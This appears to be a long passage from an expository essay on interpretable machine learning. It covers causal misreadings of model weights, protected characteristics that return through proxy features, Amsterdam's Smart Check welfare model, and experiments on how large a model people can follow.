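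Another group on the project was training a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors told the researchers that the pattern was probably real, because they considered asthma so dangerous. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster.

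Suppose that 11 per cent of patients without asthma die. Among patients with asthma, 5 per cent die if they get intensive care and 20 per cent die if they are sent home. All the asthma patients in the records got intensive care, so logistic regression gives asthma a weight of about −0.85. A hospital that used this model to choose whom to send home would start with some of the patients who most needed a bed. For that decision, the weight should be about +0.70.

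The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a network, but not what else the network had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The project went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also given asthma a negative weight, but someone could change it to zero or a positive number.

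Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with some added pairs of features on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients. On another 4,352, it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression or a random forest. The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these had the same cause as the asthma pattern and said they would remove or redraw the two curves if further investigation confirmed it.

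Defenders of transparent models have good reason to cite this case. The network was accurate on test patients because hospitals had treated them the same way as the training patients. No accuracy test on the old records could have revealed the problem, so someone had to read a rule and find it odd.

But the readable models contained the dangerous pattern too. People caught it because doctors already knew that asthma is bad for the lungs. A misleading weight with the expected sign would have raised no suspicion. The model also showed a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, had not been tested, presumably because doctors skip the test when a patient looks healthy. Few people would conclude that skipping the test protects anyone, but curves for ordinary medical features are harder to judge. In the GAM, risk jumps at about age 67. Caruana and colleagues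 suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or insurance, but they say that overfitting or unmeasured features could also be responsible. They warn that because their models are intelligible, "it is tempting to interpret them causally".

Readers also couldn't learn from the model what the weight should be. In the invented figures, setting the weight to zero would give patients with asthma a predicted risk of 11 per cent, still far below the 20 per cent they would face at home. The records have no information about that 20 per cent, so a doctor who redraws the curve has to estimate it from experience. The finished model then looks as though all its curves came from the data.

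Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want the model to predict low mortality for patients with asthma, since they do tend to survive. The original weight is therefore right for the insurer but wrong for the hospital, because only the hospital would use the model to change the treatment that produced the pattern. He also says that removing asthma from the data doesn't solve the problem, probably because other features, such as wheezing, would then carry part of the same pattern, where it would be harder to find. He prefers to keep asthma in the data during training and edit its curve afterwards.

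### Advice to people who want a better score

Loan applicants also want to know what to change. In the loan model, a woman with three late payments and an income of 50,000 has a predicted default risk of 18 per cent. The prediction would fall to 12 per cent if she persuaded a bank to delete one late payment from her file as a goodwill gesture, or if she earned 25,000 more a year. But the extra income would probably make her more able to repay, while the deletion would leave her finances unchanged. If the lender approved her after the deletion because of the 12 per cent prediction, both of them would be taking on a risk closer to 18 per cent.

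Lipton reports that FICO trains its credit-scoring models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Lipton also notes that borrowers can improve some of the features at will. Someone who owes 3,000 on cards with a combined limit of 6,000 is using half of her credit. If she gets the limit raised to 10,000 without spending more, she is using 30 per cent. She can also open new accounts. Neither step improves her ability to pay, and if enough borrowers do the same, these features will predict default less well. Advice to take these steps is still useful to someone who only wants the loan, as long as nobody presents it as a way to become a safer borrower.

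The opposite mistake is to ignore something worth changing because its weight is small. *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (2017) warns that the feature with a high weight may not be the best one to change to heal a patient, and that feature selection may drop important causes. In the heart example, the lasso would drop exercise because it adds no predictive information beyond blood pressure. Crutzen and Peters (2023), in *The regression trap*, report that researchers commonly use regression weights to choose which beliefs or attitudes a health campaign should target, and argue that the weights are unsuitable for this because such factors overlap.

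### Experiments on causal reading

*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) provides direct evidence that explanations of predictions change what people think would work in the real world. The study asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom, who wants a higher salary, and to rate nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. One group saw only the factors. A second also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third learned all this and also read, for each factor, what would have changed the prediction, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

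Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary. The explanations made people significantly more willing to recommend the factors but, compared with seeing the prediction alone, did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary. The effect on recommendations was fairly small, and it was not significant for education and job sector, which people already rated highly. Recommending an office plant is also a rather indirect measure of causal belief, since someone might suggest it just because it can do no harm.

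A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the finding and tested a remedy. Half the participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with higher salary need not cause it. Among them, those who had also read the explanations were no more willing to recommend the factors than those who had seen only the prediction. But the note had a page to itself, and the researchers reminded participants of it before they answered, so a footnote under a scorecard might be much less effective.

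In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied a related error. They interviewed nine people about explanations of a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. When people wanted to know something an explanation did not show, they often filled the gap with their own assumptions. One explanation showed how much each feature had raised or lowered an applicant's score, and Xuan and colleagues give the example of a reader who wrongly takes this to show which way to change the feature. A short credit history and a large debt can both lower a score, but the applicant would want to lengthen the history and reduce the debt. Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct such errors. In an online study with 316 participants, a chatbot that pointed out what an explanation could not show, and then supplied one that could, made people significantly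 better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

Mistaking which way to change a feature is an error about the model. Displaying a linear model's weights would help prevent it, since their signs show which way each feature moves the score. Seeing the weights might also make people more confident about which way each feature moves the outcome. None of these experiments tested that effect, because participants saw explanations of predictions, not a complete transparent model.

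The closest evidence on weights themselves comes from studies of researchers, who should be better prepared than most readers. Collyer (2024), in *The eye of the beholder*, interviewed 45 academics from eight countries about regression weights and found that some saw regression as a way of discovering "real" relationships. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* reports an experiment in which 142 psychologists rated hypothetical studies that used either openly causal language or the vaguer statistical language customary in psychology. The vaguer wording did not make them less likely to think a study supported a policy recommendation, and may have made them more likely to. They also rated the vaguely worded studies as better designed and analysed. Avoiding the word "cause" therefore seems to do little to prevent causal readings, whereas Tešić and Hahn's explicit warning did reduce the effect.

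Published papers also contain such readings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims made in applied work, such as that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon", and says that no standard method for measuring a feature's contribution supports them without strong further assumptions. Research on transparent models still encourages such readings. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents a method that builds a separate linear rule for each case, and its abstract says that feature contributions can help identify "biomarkers or risk genes". The method's accuracy was, on average, only 1.1 percentage points below that of the large model that guides it. But in artificial data where the researchers knew which features had generated each outcome, the weights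 picked out those features with an F1 score of only 0.54, where 1 would mean finding all of them and no others, even though the method was given the number of features to look for, which a geneticist would not know.

### Rudin's reply

Rudin answers that interpretability and causality are "generally separate topics". Her example, in a 2025 essay on Breiman, is reoffending. Past crimes help predict future crimes but, she says, do not cause them, so asking for a causal model makes no sense, while a readable predictive model is still useful. In genetics, by contrast, the whole aim may be to find the gene that causes a disease, and prediction hardly matters. Rudin thinks Breiman was mistaken to hope that a simple model would serve both purposes.

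Her example is more doubtful than she suggests, because a conviction can make someone lose a job or a home, which may well make another offence more likely. But the general point doesn't depend on her example. A forecast can be useful even if none of its features are causes, as with the model that predicts reading ability from shoe size.

For causal questions, Rudin prefers methods that don't rely on examining a single model. To estimate what a feature does for one person, she would match that person with others who are almost identical except for that feature, and compare their outcomes. In the flu example, comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people separately among the old and the young correctly shows that vaccination halves the risk. Matching doesn't assume that effects are linear or additive, and readers can look at the matched people and object if they aren't alike.

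But matching needs much the same knowledge as regression. If the town's records didn't include age, matching would make the vaccine look harmful, just as the regression did. The 46 features in the pneumonia data describe patients' histories, examinations and test results but not the treatment they later received, so matching patients with asthma to similar patients without it would probably still have made asthma seem to lower the risk of death.

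Rudin's reply explains convincingly what transparent models are for, and it refutes the case for rejecting them because their weights aren't causal effects. But it doesn't answer the criticism that people will read the weights causally anyway. She acknowledges that some people don't consider a model interpretable unless it has a causal interpretation, and those people are likely to misread a purely predictive one. She could fairly add that black boxes are no safer in this respect, since the people in Tešić and Hahn's experiments drew causal conclusions about a system whose workings they never saw.

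A hospital or lender that publishes a transparent model could state that its weights are only predictive. It could also say, for each feature that people might try to change, whether there is evidence that changing it affects the outcome, and where that evidence comes from. For body mass index in the sleep apnea score, the publisher would have to cite studies of patients who lost weight, because the records used to build the score can't show by themselves whether losing weight affects sleep apnea.

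## Protected characteristics that return through other features

Designers often leave sex and ethnicity out of a model so that it cannot treat people differently because of them. With a transparent model, anyone can confirm the omission by reading the list of features. But a listed feature may be a *proxy*, meaning it carries information about a protected characteristic. A postcode may indicate someone's ethnicity, and a long break in employment may indicate their sex. If the missing characteristic would have helped predict the outcome, the training algorithm adjusts the weights of its proxies to compensate.

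*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* defines a proxy as a part of a model that correlates closely with the protected characteristic and also influences the model's output. A reader can judge the influence from the weights, but the correlation depends on the people the model scores, so even a short equation doesn't show it.

Several features can also act together as a proxy for a protected characteristic. In a simulation from *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two features jointly carried information about group membership. Removing one of them and retraining the model raised the measured discrimination from 14.0 to 24.8 per cent. Deleting suspicious features one by one can therefore increase discrimination.

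### How leaving out the group changes the other weights

Suppose that an outcome y depends on a permitted feature x and on membership of a group, with g = 1 for members and 0 for everyone else:

y = α + βx + γg + noise

Here γ is the difference in outcome between members and non-members who have the same x. This difference could come from poverty, discrimination, or some other factor missing from the data, rather than from membership itself.

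The designers now remove g. To see what happens to the weight on x, write down the best linear prediction of membership from x:

g = a + δx + remainder

The slope δ measures how much more common membership is among people with a higher x. Least squares makes the remainder uncorrelated with x. Substituting this into the equation for y gives

y = (α + γa) + (β + γδ)x + (noise + γ × remainder)

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with x, so the model without g gives x a weight of β + γδ, where β is what x adds among people of the same group and γδ comes from the information x contains about the group.

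Take a lender who predicts the risk of default in percentage points. Let x be 1 for people who live in a certain district and 0 for everyone else. The starting risk α is 5, living in the district adds 2 points (β = 2), and group membership adds 10 (γ = 10). Members make up 80 per cent of the people in the district and 20 per cent of those elsewhere, so δ is 0.6. If the lender leaves out the group, the equation becomes

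risk = 7 + 8 × (1 if the person lives in the district)

A reader would conclude from this that living in the district adds 8 points, but 6 of those points reflect group membership. The model also overstates the risk for non-members who live in the district, predicting that 15 per cent will default when only 7 per cent do.

This happens only if both γ and δ differ from zero. If γ is zero, x keeps its own weight, even if nearly everyone in the district belongs to the group. The product γδ can also have the opposite sign from β. With γ = −5, the district would get a weight of 2 − 3 = −1, and living there would appear to reduce risk. When a model has several features, each feature's δ is its weight in the best prediction of the group from all of them at once, so checking each feature's correlation with the group separately isn't enough.

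Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, give a similar example with 100 invented defendants, half of them black. Forty of the black defendants and 15 of the white ones have a criminal record. A record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk of missing a court date in a model that includes race, and 70.7 points in one that leaves it out. The formula accounts for the difference. Race has a weight γ of 33.0 points in the first model, and black defendants make up 73 per cent of those with a record and 22 per cent of the rest, so δ is 0.505 and γδ is about 16.7 points.

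Yang and Dobbie looked at eight prediction tools that American police, courts and parole boards use. All eight leave out race and include some measure of past crime. Some also leave out education or employment, and Yang and Dobbie find no clear principle behind these choices. The designers of one parole score, for example, dropped employment and education because they were "heavily correlated with race" but kept prior convictions. Dropping every proxy for race isn't realistic, since nearly all the inputs to such tools correlate with it.

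### Averaging the group out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a different remedy, which they illustrate with an American system for profiling unemployed workers. It has two steps:

1. Train the model with the group included, so that the other features don't have to stand in for it. In the lender's case, the district gets its own weight of 2.
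2. When making predictions, give everyone the same value for the group, namely its average in the population.

If half the population belongs to the group, the second step adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 points for everyone, and the lender's equation becomes

risk = 10 + 2 × (1 if the person lives in the district)

The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming that half the population lives in the district. The last column is the average squared error beyond that caused by noise.

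| Model uses | Average prediction for members | Average prediction for others | Gap | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District and group | 16.6 | 5.4 | 11.2 | 0 |
| District, with the group left out | 13.4 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 16 |
| District, with the group averaged out | 11.6 | 10.4 | 1.2 | 25 |
| Neither | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 | 32 |

Pope and Sydnor say that their method keeps its accuracy compared with a ban on contentious features, and the table supports this, since the method's 25 is better than the ban's 32. The method is less accurate than leaving out only the group, because the district no longer stands in for membership. It removes this proxy effect but does not make the groups' predictions equal. A gap of 1.2 points remains because members more often live in the district, and living there itself adds 2 points.

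It also can't repair a feature that is itself biased. In the earlier hiring example, the test favoured men and sex was a suppressor that corrected for this, so averaging out sex would leave men with their six-point advantage.

This remedy is legally difficult because the lender has to record each past borrower's group and use it in training. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), most scholars of American law have assumed that leaving out protected characteristics is necessary to avoid *disparate treatment*, the American term for treating people differently because of such a characteristic. They have also assumed that leaving them out is sufficient, unless someone picks features in order to harm a group. If leaving them out is necessary, the first step of the remedy is unlawful. Yang and Dobbie, who recommend essentially the same procedure, argue that it respects equal protection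 better than the usual practice, because two people who differ only in race get the same prediction and nobody is disadvantaged by the proxy effect. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that many ways of considering race during design do not discriminate against anyone. But if a court finds that a design discriminates, the designers have to defend it under affirmative action doctrine, which imposes a heavy burden of justification.

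IAPP's *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* explains that an organisation in Europe may not know the ethnicity of its applicants, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle bans the use of such data. The EU's AI Act makes an exception where using the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

A borrower who sees the finished equation can't tell whether the lender has applied the remedy. The corrected and ordinary models use the same single feature, and a weight of 2 doesn't look more neutral than a weight of 8.

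### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed most of the advice on building a fair and transparent model. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, which was meant to choose which welfare applications investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It gave its models and documents to investigative journalists, who published their analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

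Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees. Its 15 features included earlier applications for benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

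A council of benefit recipients and their advocates reviewed the plans. Its objections led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. The council still opposed the project, and argued in March 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The city then ran the model on nearly a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model, where a blameless applicant is one whose application did not warrant an investigation:

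| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 33.33% | 39.60% |

A blameless applicant without Dutch nationality was about 1.7 times as likely to face an investigation as a blameless Dutch one, although flags on Dutch applications were more often mistaken. The city chose to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly over the groups. By the measure it used for this, applicants with a non-Western nationality did almost twice as badly as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

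The city had also measured its own caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they adopt a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, and were more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals by mistake.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones were labelled worth investigating. Counting each labelled non-Western case as 5/6 of a case and each labelled Western case as 5/4 gives both groups 50. Swapping the two weights for the remaining cases keeps each group's total at 100. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer helps predict the label, so γ is zero for nationality taken alone and the other features are less likely to stand in for it.

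This worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of mistaken flags, although men were still at a disadvantage. The city wrote in its Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to a combination of groups, such as women with a migration background.

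In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. (The register dates the pilot to April to July, Lighthouse Reports to June to August.) The earlier disparities reversed, and the model was now 22 per cent more likely to flag women by mistake than men, and more likely to flag Dutch applicants by mistake than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that warranted investigation. In late November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs cancelled the project, which had cost roughly 500,000 euros. Caseworkers went back to screening the applications, and the city had measured their bias but not corrected it.

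### Proxies, labels and a changed population

Smart Check never received anyone's nationality, so two applicants with the same 15 values always got the same score. The gap in flag rates must therefore have come from differences between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in those 15 features.

The curves did not necessarily contain a proxy effect in the sense of γδ. Perhaps non-Dutch applicants had moved house more often, and people who move often make more mistakes on the form, whatever their nationality. In that case, the curve for the number of addresses would have looked the same with nationality in the model. Retraining the original model with nationality included would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

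The labels are another possible source of the gap. The city admitted that deciding which past applications were worth investigating involved subjective judgement. If staff had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the model would have learned to reproduce that bias by giving more weight to features common among them. Error rates can hide this bias, because when the model flags an applicant whom staff wrongly considered suspect, the flag counts as correct.

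The percentages in the table imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones in the data had the label. The gap could reflect a real difference, harsher judgement, or the way caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. Suppose that in both groups 40 of every 1,000 applications contain a serious mistake, and caseworkers find them all. If they investigate 100 Dutch and 60 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000, mistakes will appear in 40 per cent of the Dutch files and 67 per cent of the non-Dutch ones. A model trained on those files would treat the features of non-Dutch applicants as riskier because caseworkers had investigated too many Dutch people. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but it would explain why the original model and the caseworkers were biased in opposite directions.

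None of this explains why the disparities reversed in the pilot. More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off of 0.56 was therefore too low for the live population, which would explain the excess investigations. A higher cut-off could have fixed that, but the journalists find the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The reweighting was fitted to the link between nationality and the label in old files, so it may have overcorrected if that link was weaker among new applicants. Chance may also have contributed, because dividing 1,600 applications into groups and counting only the mistaken flags leaves fairly small numbers.

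Proxies allowed nationality to affect the scores, but the labels and the change of population may have determined which nationality suffered. Someone reading the 15 curves could not have predicted that.

### Simplification can make the group informative

Smart Check's designers chose a model that people could read. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue that simplifying a model can itself harm a disadvantaged group, even when the labels are perfect and the population doesn't change.

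They imagine a college or employer that ranks applicants and admits the best. Each applicant has a set of features x and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. The applicant's true quality f(x) depends only on the features, so two people with the same features are equally good, whatever their group. The disadvantage is that fewer members of D have the features that go with high quality. Formally, if f(x) is higher than f(x′), then

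(number in A with x) / (number in D with x) > (number in A with x′) / (number in D with x′)

A simplification puts applicants with different features into one *cell* and assigns them all the cell's average quality. A cell counts as simple only if it fixes the values of some features and ignores the rest. Dropping a feature creates such cells, and so does a decision tree, where each end point fixes only the features on its path.

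Suppose each group has 100 applicants with equal grades, and the college stops reading essays. In group A, 80 applicants have strong essays, with a quality of 1, and in group D 40 do. All the other essays have a quality of 0.5. Without essays, everyone falls into the same cell and gets the same score:

(120 × 1 + 80 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.8

The average quality is 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group D. When the college read the essays, an applicant's group gave it no further information about quality. Now that it no longer reads them, an applicant from A has a higher expected quality than one from D, so a college that cares only about quality has a reason to ask about group membership.

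One of the paper's two theorems is that this happens with every simplification that ignores the group and mixes applicants of different quality in at least one cell. Splitting the cells by group makes the admitted applicants better on average and reduces the share who come from D.

The effect can be so strong that group membership predicts suitability better than a real qualification does. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider applicants who are suitable if they have at least two of three qualifications. In their example, 90 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group D have each qualification, independently of the others. If an employer hires half of the applicants and may ask only one question, hiring those with a given qualification means that 91 per cent of hires are suitable. Hiring group A instead raises this to 97 per cent, although membership has no bearing on suitability once the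 qualifications are known.

The theorem also shows where the γ in the omission formula can come from. When the model includes the essays, γ is zero and proxies for the group add nothing. Removing the essays changes γ to 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. If the college then keeps a feature for a district where 80 per cent of applicants belong to D, against 20 per cent elsewhere, that feature becomes a proxy for the group. It gets a weight of 0.6 × −0.2 = −0.12, even if where people live has no connection with how well they write.

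Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race.

### Whether the better rule must use the group

The other theorem says that every simple rule can be improved for both sides. Let V(r) be the average quality of those admitted when a fraction r of applicants get in, and W(r) the share of them who come from D. For any simple rule g there is another rule h with

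V_h(r) ≥ V_g(r) and W_h(r) ≥ W_g(r) for every r

and with both strictly greater for at least one r.

The proof identifies applicants whom the simple rule has grouped badly. If a cell mixes both groups, its best applicants usually include some from D. Moving them into their own cell lets them rank higher, which raises both the quality and the share of D among those admitted early. Otherwise, one can move some of the weakest applicants from A further down. The proof is harder when the rule already separates the groups. In that case, some applicants from A necessarily rank above applicants from D with identical features, and the proof corrects this, sometimes by moving only a random fraction of them.

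With 120 places at the college, the options look like this:

| Rule | Average quality | Places for group D |
|---|---|---|
| No essays: draw lots among everyone | 0.80 | 60 |
| No essays: admit group A first | 0.87 | 20 |
| Admit D's strong essays first, then draw lots | 0.83 | 70 |
| Admit all the strong essays | 1.00 | 40 |

The third rule beats the lottery on both counts, as the theorem guarantees. But it gives a strong essay from D priority over an equally strong essay from A, so it has to use each applicant's group. In this example, no rule that ignores the group can improve on both counts. Favouring strong essays raises quality but gives D fewer places, since two-thirds of the strong essays come from A.

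The last row shows that going back to the full model, which reads every essay and ignores the group, gives D 40 places instead of 60. The theorem therefore shows that some more complex rule does better on both measures, not that complex models are fairer than simple ones. That rule may be illegal if the groups are defined by sex or ethnicity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that their improvements use group membership mainly to undo the harm from simplification. They add that the groups could instead reflect something a college may lawfully consider, such as coming from a poor region.

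The results depend on other assumptions too:

- Quality must not depend on the group once all the features are known. If the features are biased measurements, like the hiring test that favoured men, this fails.
- D has to be scarcer at every higher level of quality, and a lower average isn't enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example where the averages are 0.182 for A and 0.174 for D, but D has more of the very best applicants. One simple rule in that example can't be improved on both counts.
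- Each cell's score must equal its true average. A linear equation doesn't generally meet this condition, and whether the theorems extend to linear models is an open question. They therefore don't directly cover the sleep apnea score or most credit scores, although the omission formula does apply to linear models.
- Equity here means D's share of the places. Someone who cares about equal error rates, as Amsterdam did, would need a different theorem.

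The theorem about incentives seems the more useful of the two in practice, because designers can apply it without adopting an unusual rule. It shows that removing an informative feature to make a model easier to read can make group membership, and therefore its proxies, more useful for the model's predictions.

### Complex models have proxies too

A defender of short models can reply that complex models can contain proxies too. Adding features may reduce γ by supplying the facts that group membership was standing in for, as the essays did, but it also makes group membership easier to infer. If γ comes from biased labels, adding accurate features won't remove it. In the lender's example, if the extra features identified every member of the group, the model's predictions would return to those in the first row of the table, with a gap of 11.2 points instead of 4.8, even though group membership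 would still not be a listed feature.

The other reply is that short models are easier to audit, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could object to the use of age because the council had a list of variables that laypeople could discuss. With 15 features, an auditor can also retrain the model with group membership as a feature and check how each curve changes. In a model with thousands of features, information about the group may be spread so thinly that no single change looks important.

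Both replies are sound, but an audit of the equation alone would still miss the main question. Here are two populations for which a lender would get exactly the same model, risk = 7 + 8 × district:

| | District adds 2, membership adds 10 | District adds 8, membership adds 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the district (members / others) | 17 / 7 | 15 / 15 |
| Default rate elsewhere (members / others) | 15 / 5 | 7 / 7 |
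| Average prediction (members / others) | 13.4 / 8.6 | 13.4 / 8.6 |

Both columns have the same equation. They also have the same gap in average predictions, because 80 per cent of members live in the district in each case. In the right-hand column, the model describes members and non-members equally well. In the left-hand column, most of the weight on district reflects group membership, and the model predicts more than twice the real risk for non-members who live there. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs to know who defaulted in each group.

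Checking outcomes without the equation isn't enough either, because, as *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out, such a check can reveal a disparity but not its cause. The cause matters in court, where a company may defend a disparity as a business necessity, and to anyone who wants to repair the model. In the left-hand column, the equation points the auditor to the district, and retraining with the group included shows that the district's weight should be 2.

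The journalists in Amsterdam had several versions of the model and could use them to score invented applicants. They still couldn't verify the city's claims about fairness, because the GDPR prevented the city from sharing data on real applicants. So they wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data, and the staff returned only totals for each group. The journalists knew of no earlier arrangement like this, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. They had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

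The tests also covered full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. These parents were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting that helped non-Western applicants had widened that gap. The journalists found this by asking for outcomes broken down by parenthood, which they could not have learned from the 15 curves.

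## How large a model a person can follow

Critics and defenders agree that a reader who is shown a transparent model can work out its output for any case, though this holds only if the model is small enough. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could discuss a short list of features one by one, but it could not have done this with a tree of a thousand questions, even if each question were easy to read.

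How small a model has to be depends on what the reader wants to do with it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* treats following one case through a model and taking in the whole model as two kinds of simulatability. In a decision tree, the second can take much more work than the first. Suppose every case passes through ten yes-or-no questions before it reaches a *leaf*, an end point with a prediction. The full tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 questions. Another level would add one question to each case but double the number of leaves.

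| Model | Following one case | Taking in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Full binary tree of depth 10 | 10 questions | 1,023 questions, 1,024 leaves |
| Equation with 40 features | 40 multiplications, 40 additions | 40 weights and a constant |
| Ordered list of 30 rules | Up to 30 conditions | 30 rules, each limited by those above it |

The equation takes more work than the tree to follow for a single case, because every term counts. But each weight has the same effect on everyone's score, so a reader has little to take in beyond the 40 terms. In the tree, a feature can matter on one branch and not appear on the next. An applicant checking her own result needs only her own path, though it may include questions that made no difference to the result. But a regulator looking for a leaf that treats some small group badly has to check all 1,024 leaves.

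Ordered rule lists are harder to take in than they look. Consider this one:

- If income is above 80,000, accept.
- Otherwise, if there are three or more late payments, refuse.
- Otherwise, if the applicant has had the same job for five years, accept.
- Otherwise, refuse.

Someone who reads the third line alone would think that five years in a job is enough. In fact it helps only applicants who have fewer than three late payments, and those earning above 80,000 don't need it. The thirtieth rule in a long list applies only if all 29 earlier ones fail. (The Florida list for predicting arrest avoids this problem because all its rules predict arrest, so their order doesn't affect the result.)

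### Early experiments on size

Several experiments between 2011 and 2019 tested how well people use readable models, most of them quite small. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of displaying a model. According to a later study, *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), business students with no experience of the formats classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence. The results favoured decision tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. Such tables can grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no features can need up to 1,024 entries.

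Piltaver and colleagues then tested trees with 3 to 11 leaves on 69 researchers, university staff and students. Their results fit the distinction between following a case and taking in the whole model. When people only had to classify a case, they got 97.6 per cent right, and longer paths slowed them down more consistently than extra leaves did. But when they rated how easy a whole tree was to understand, the average ratings followed the number of leaves very closely (a correlation of 0.97) and the depth of the tree much less closely (0.57).

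Another task was to find an unusual property of a class, such as a bird that isn't airborne, which meant looking beyond one path in the tree. Only 72.8 per cent of answers were right, with data-mining experts scoring 89 per cent and students 64 per cent. Having to look at more than one path can't be the only reason for the low score, because people also had to do that when they checked statements against a tree, and they got 96 per cent of those right.

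*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied which kinds of complexity slow readers down. Its six experiments, each with 150 people recruited online, used decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. Participants used the rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. They had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one fact would change the answer. The table gives the average extra time for each complication, as a range across the meal and medicine experiments.

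| Complication | Extra seconds per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 (not significant) |
| A "what if" question instead of a prediction | 9 to 21 |

Rules can define a new concept and then use it elsewhere. For example, they might define "frail" as being over 80 or recently in hospital. Learning a new concept took participants about as long as reading five or six more lines, and they were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the definition each time instead of naming it. This is surprising because the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that one item can stand for a whole group of others, which suggests that named concepts should help. Each named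 concept appeared only twice in the rules, which may be too few times to justify the effort of learning it.

None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. This is only partly reassuring, because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and analysed only 367 of the 900, mainly those who had passed a set of practice questions. Accuracy was lower on "what if" questions. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering these correctly were at most a quarter of the odds for predictions.

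### Counting operations

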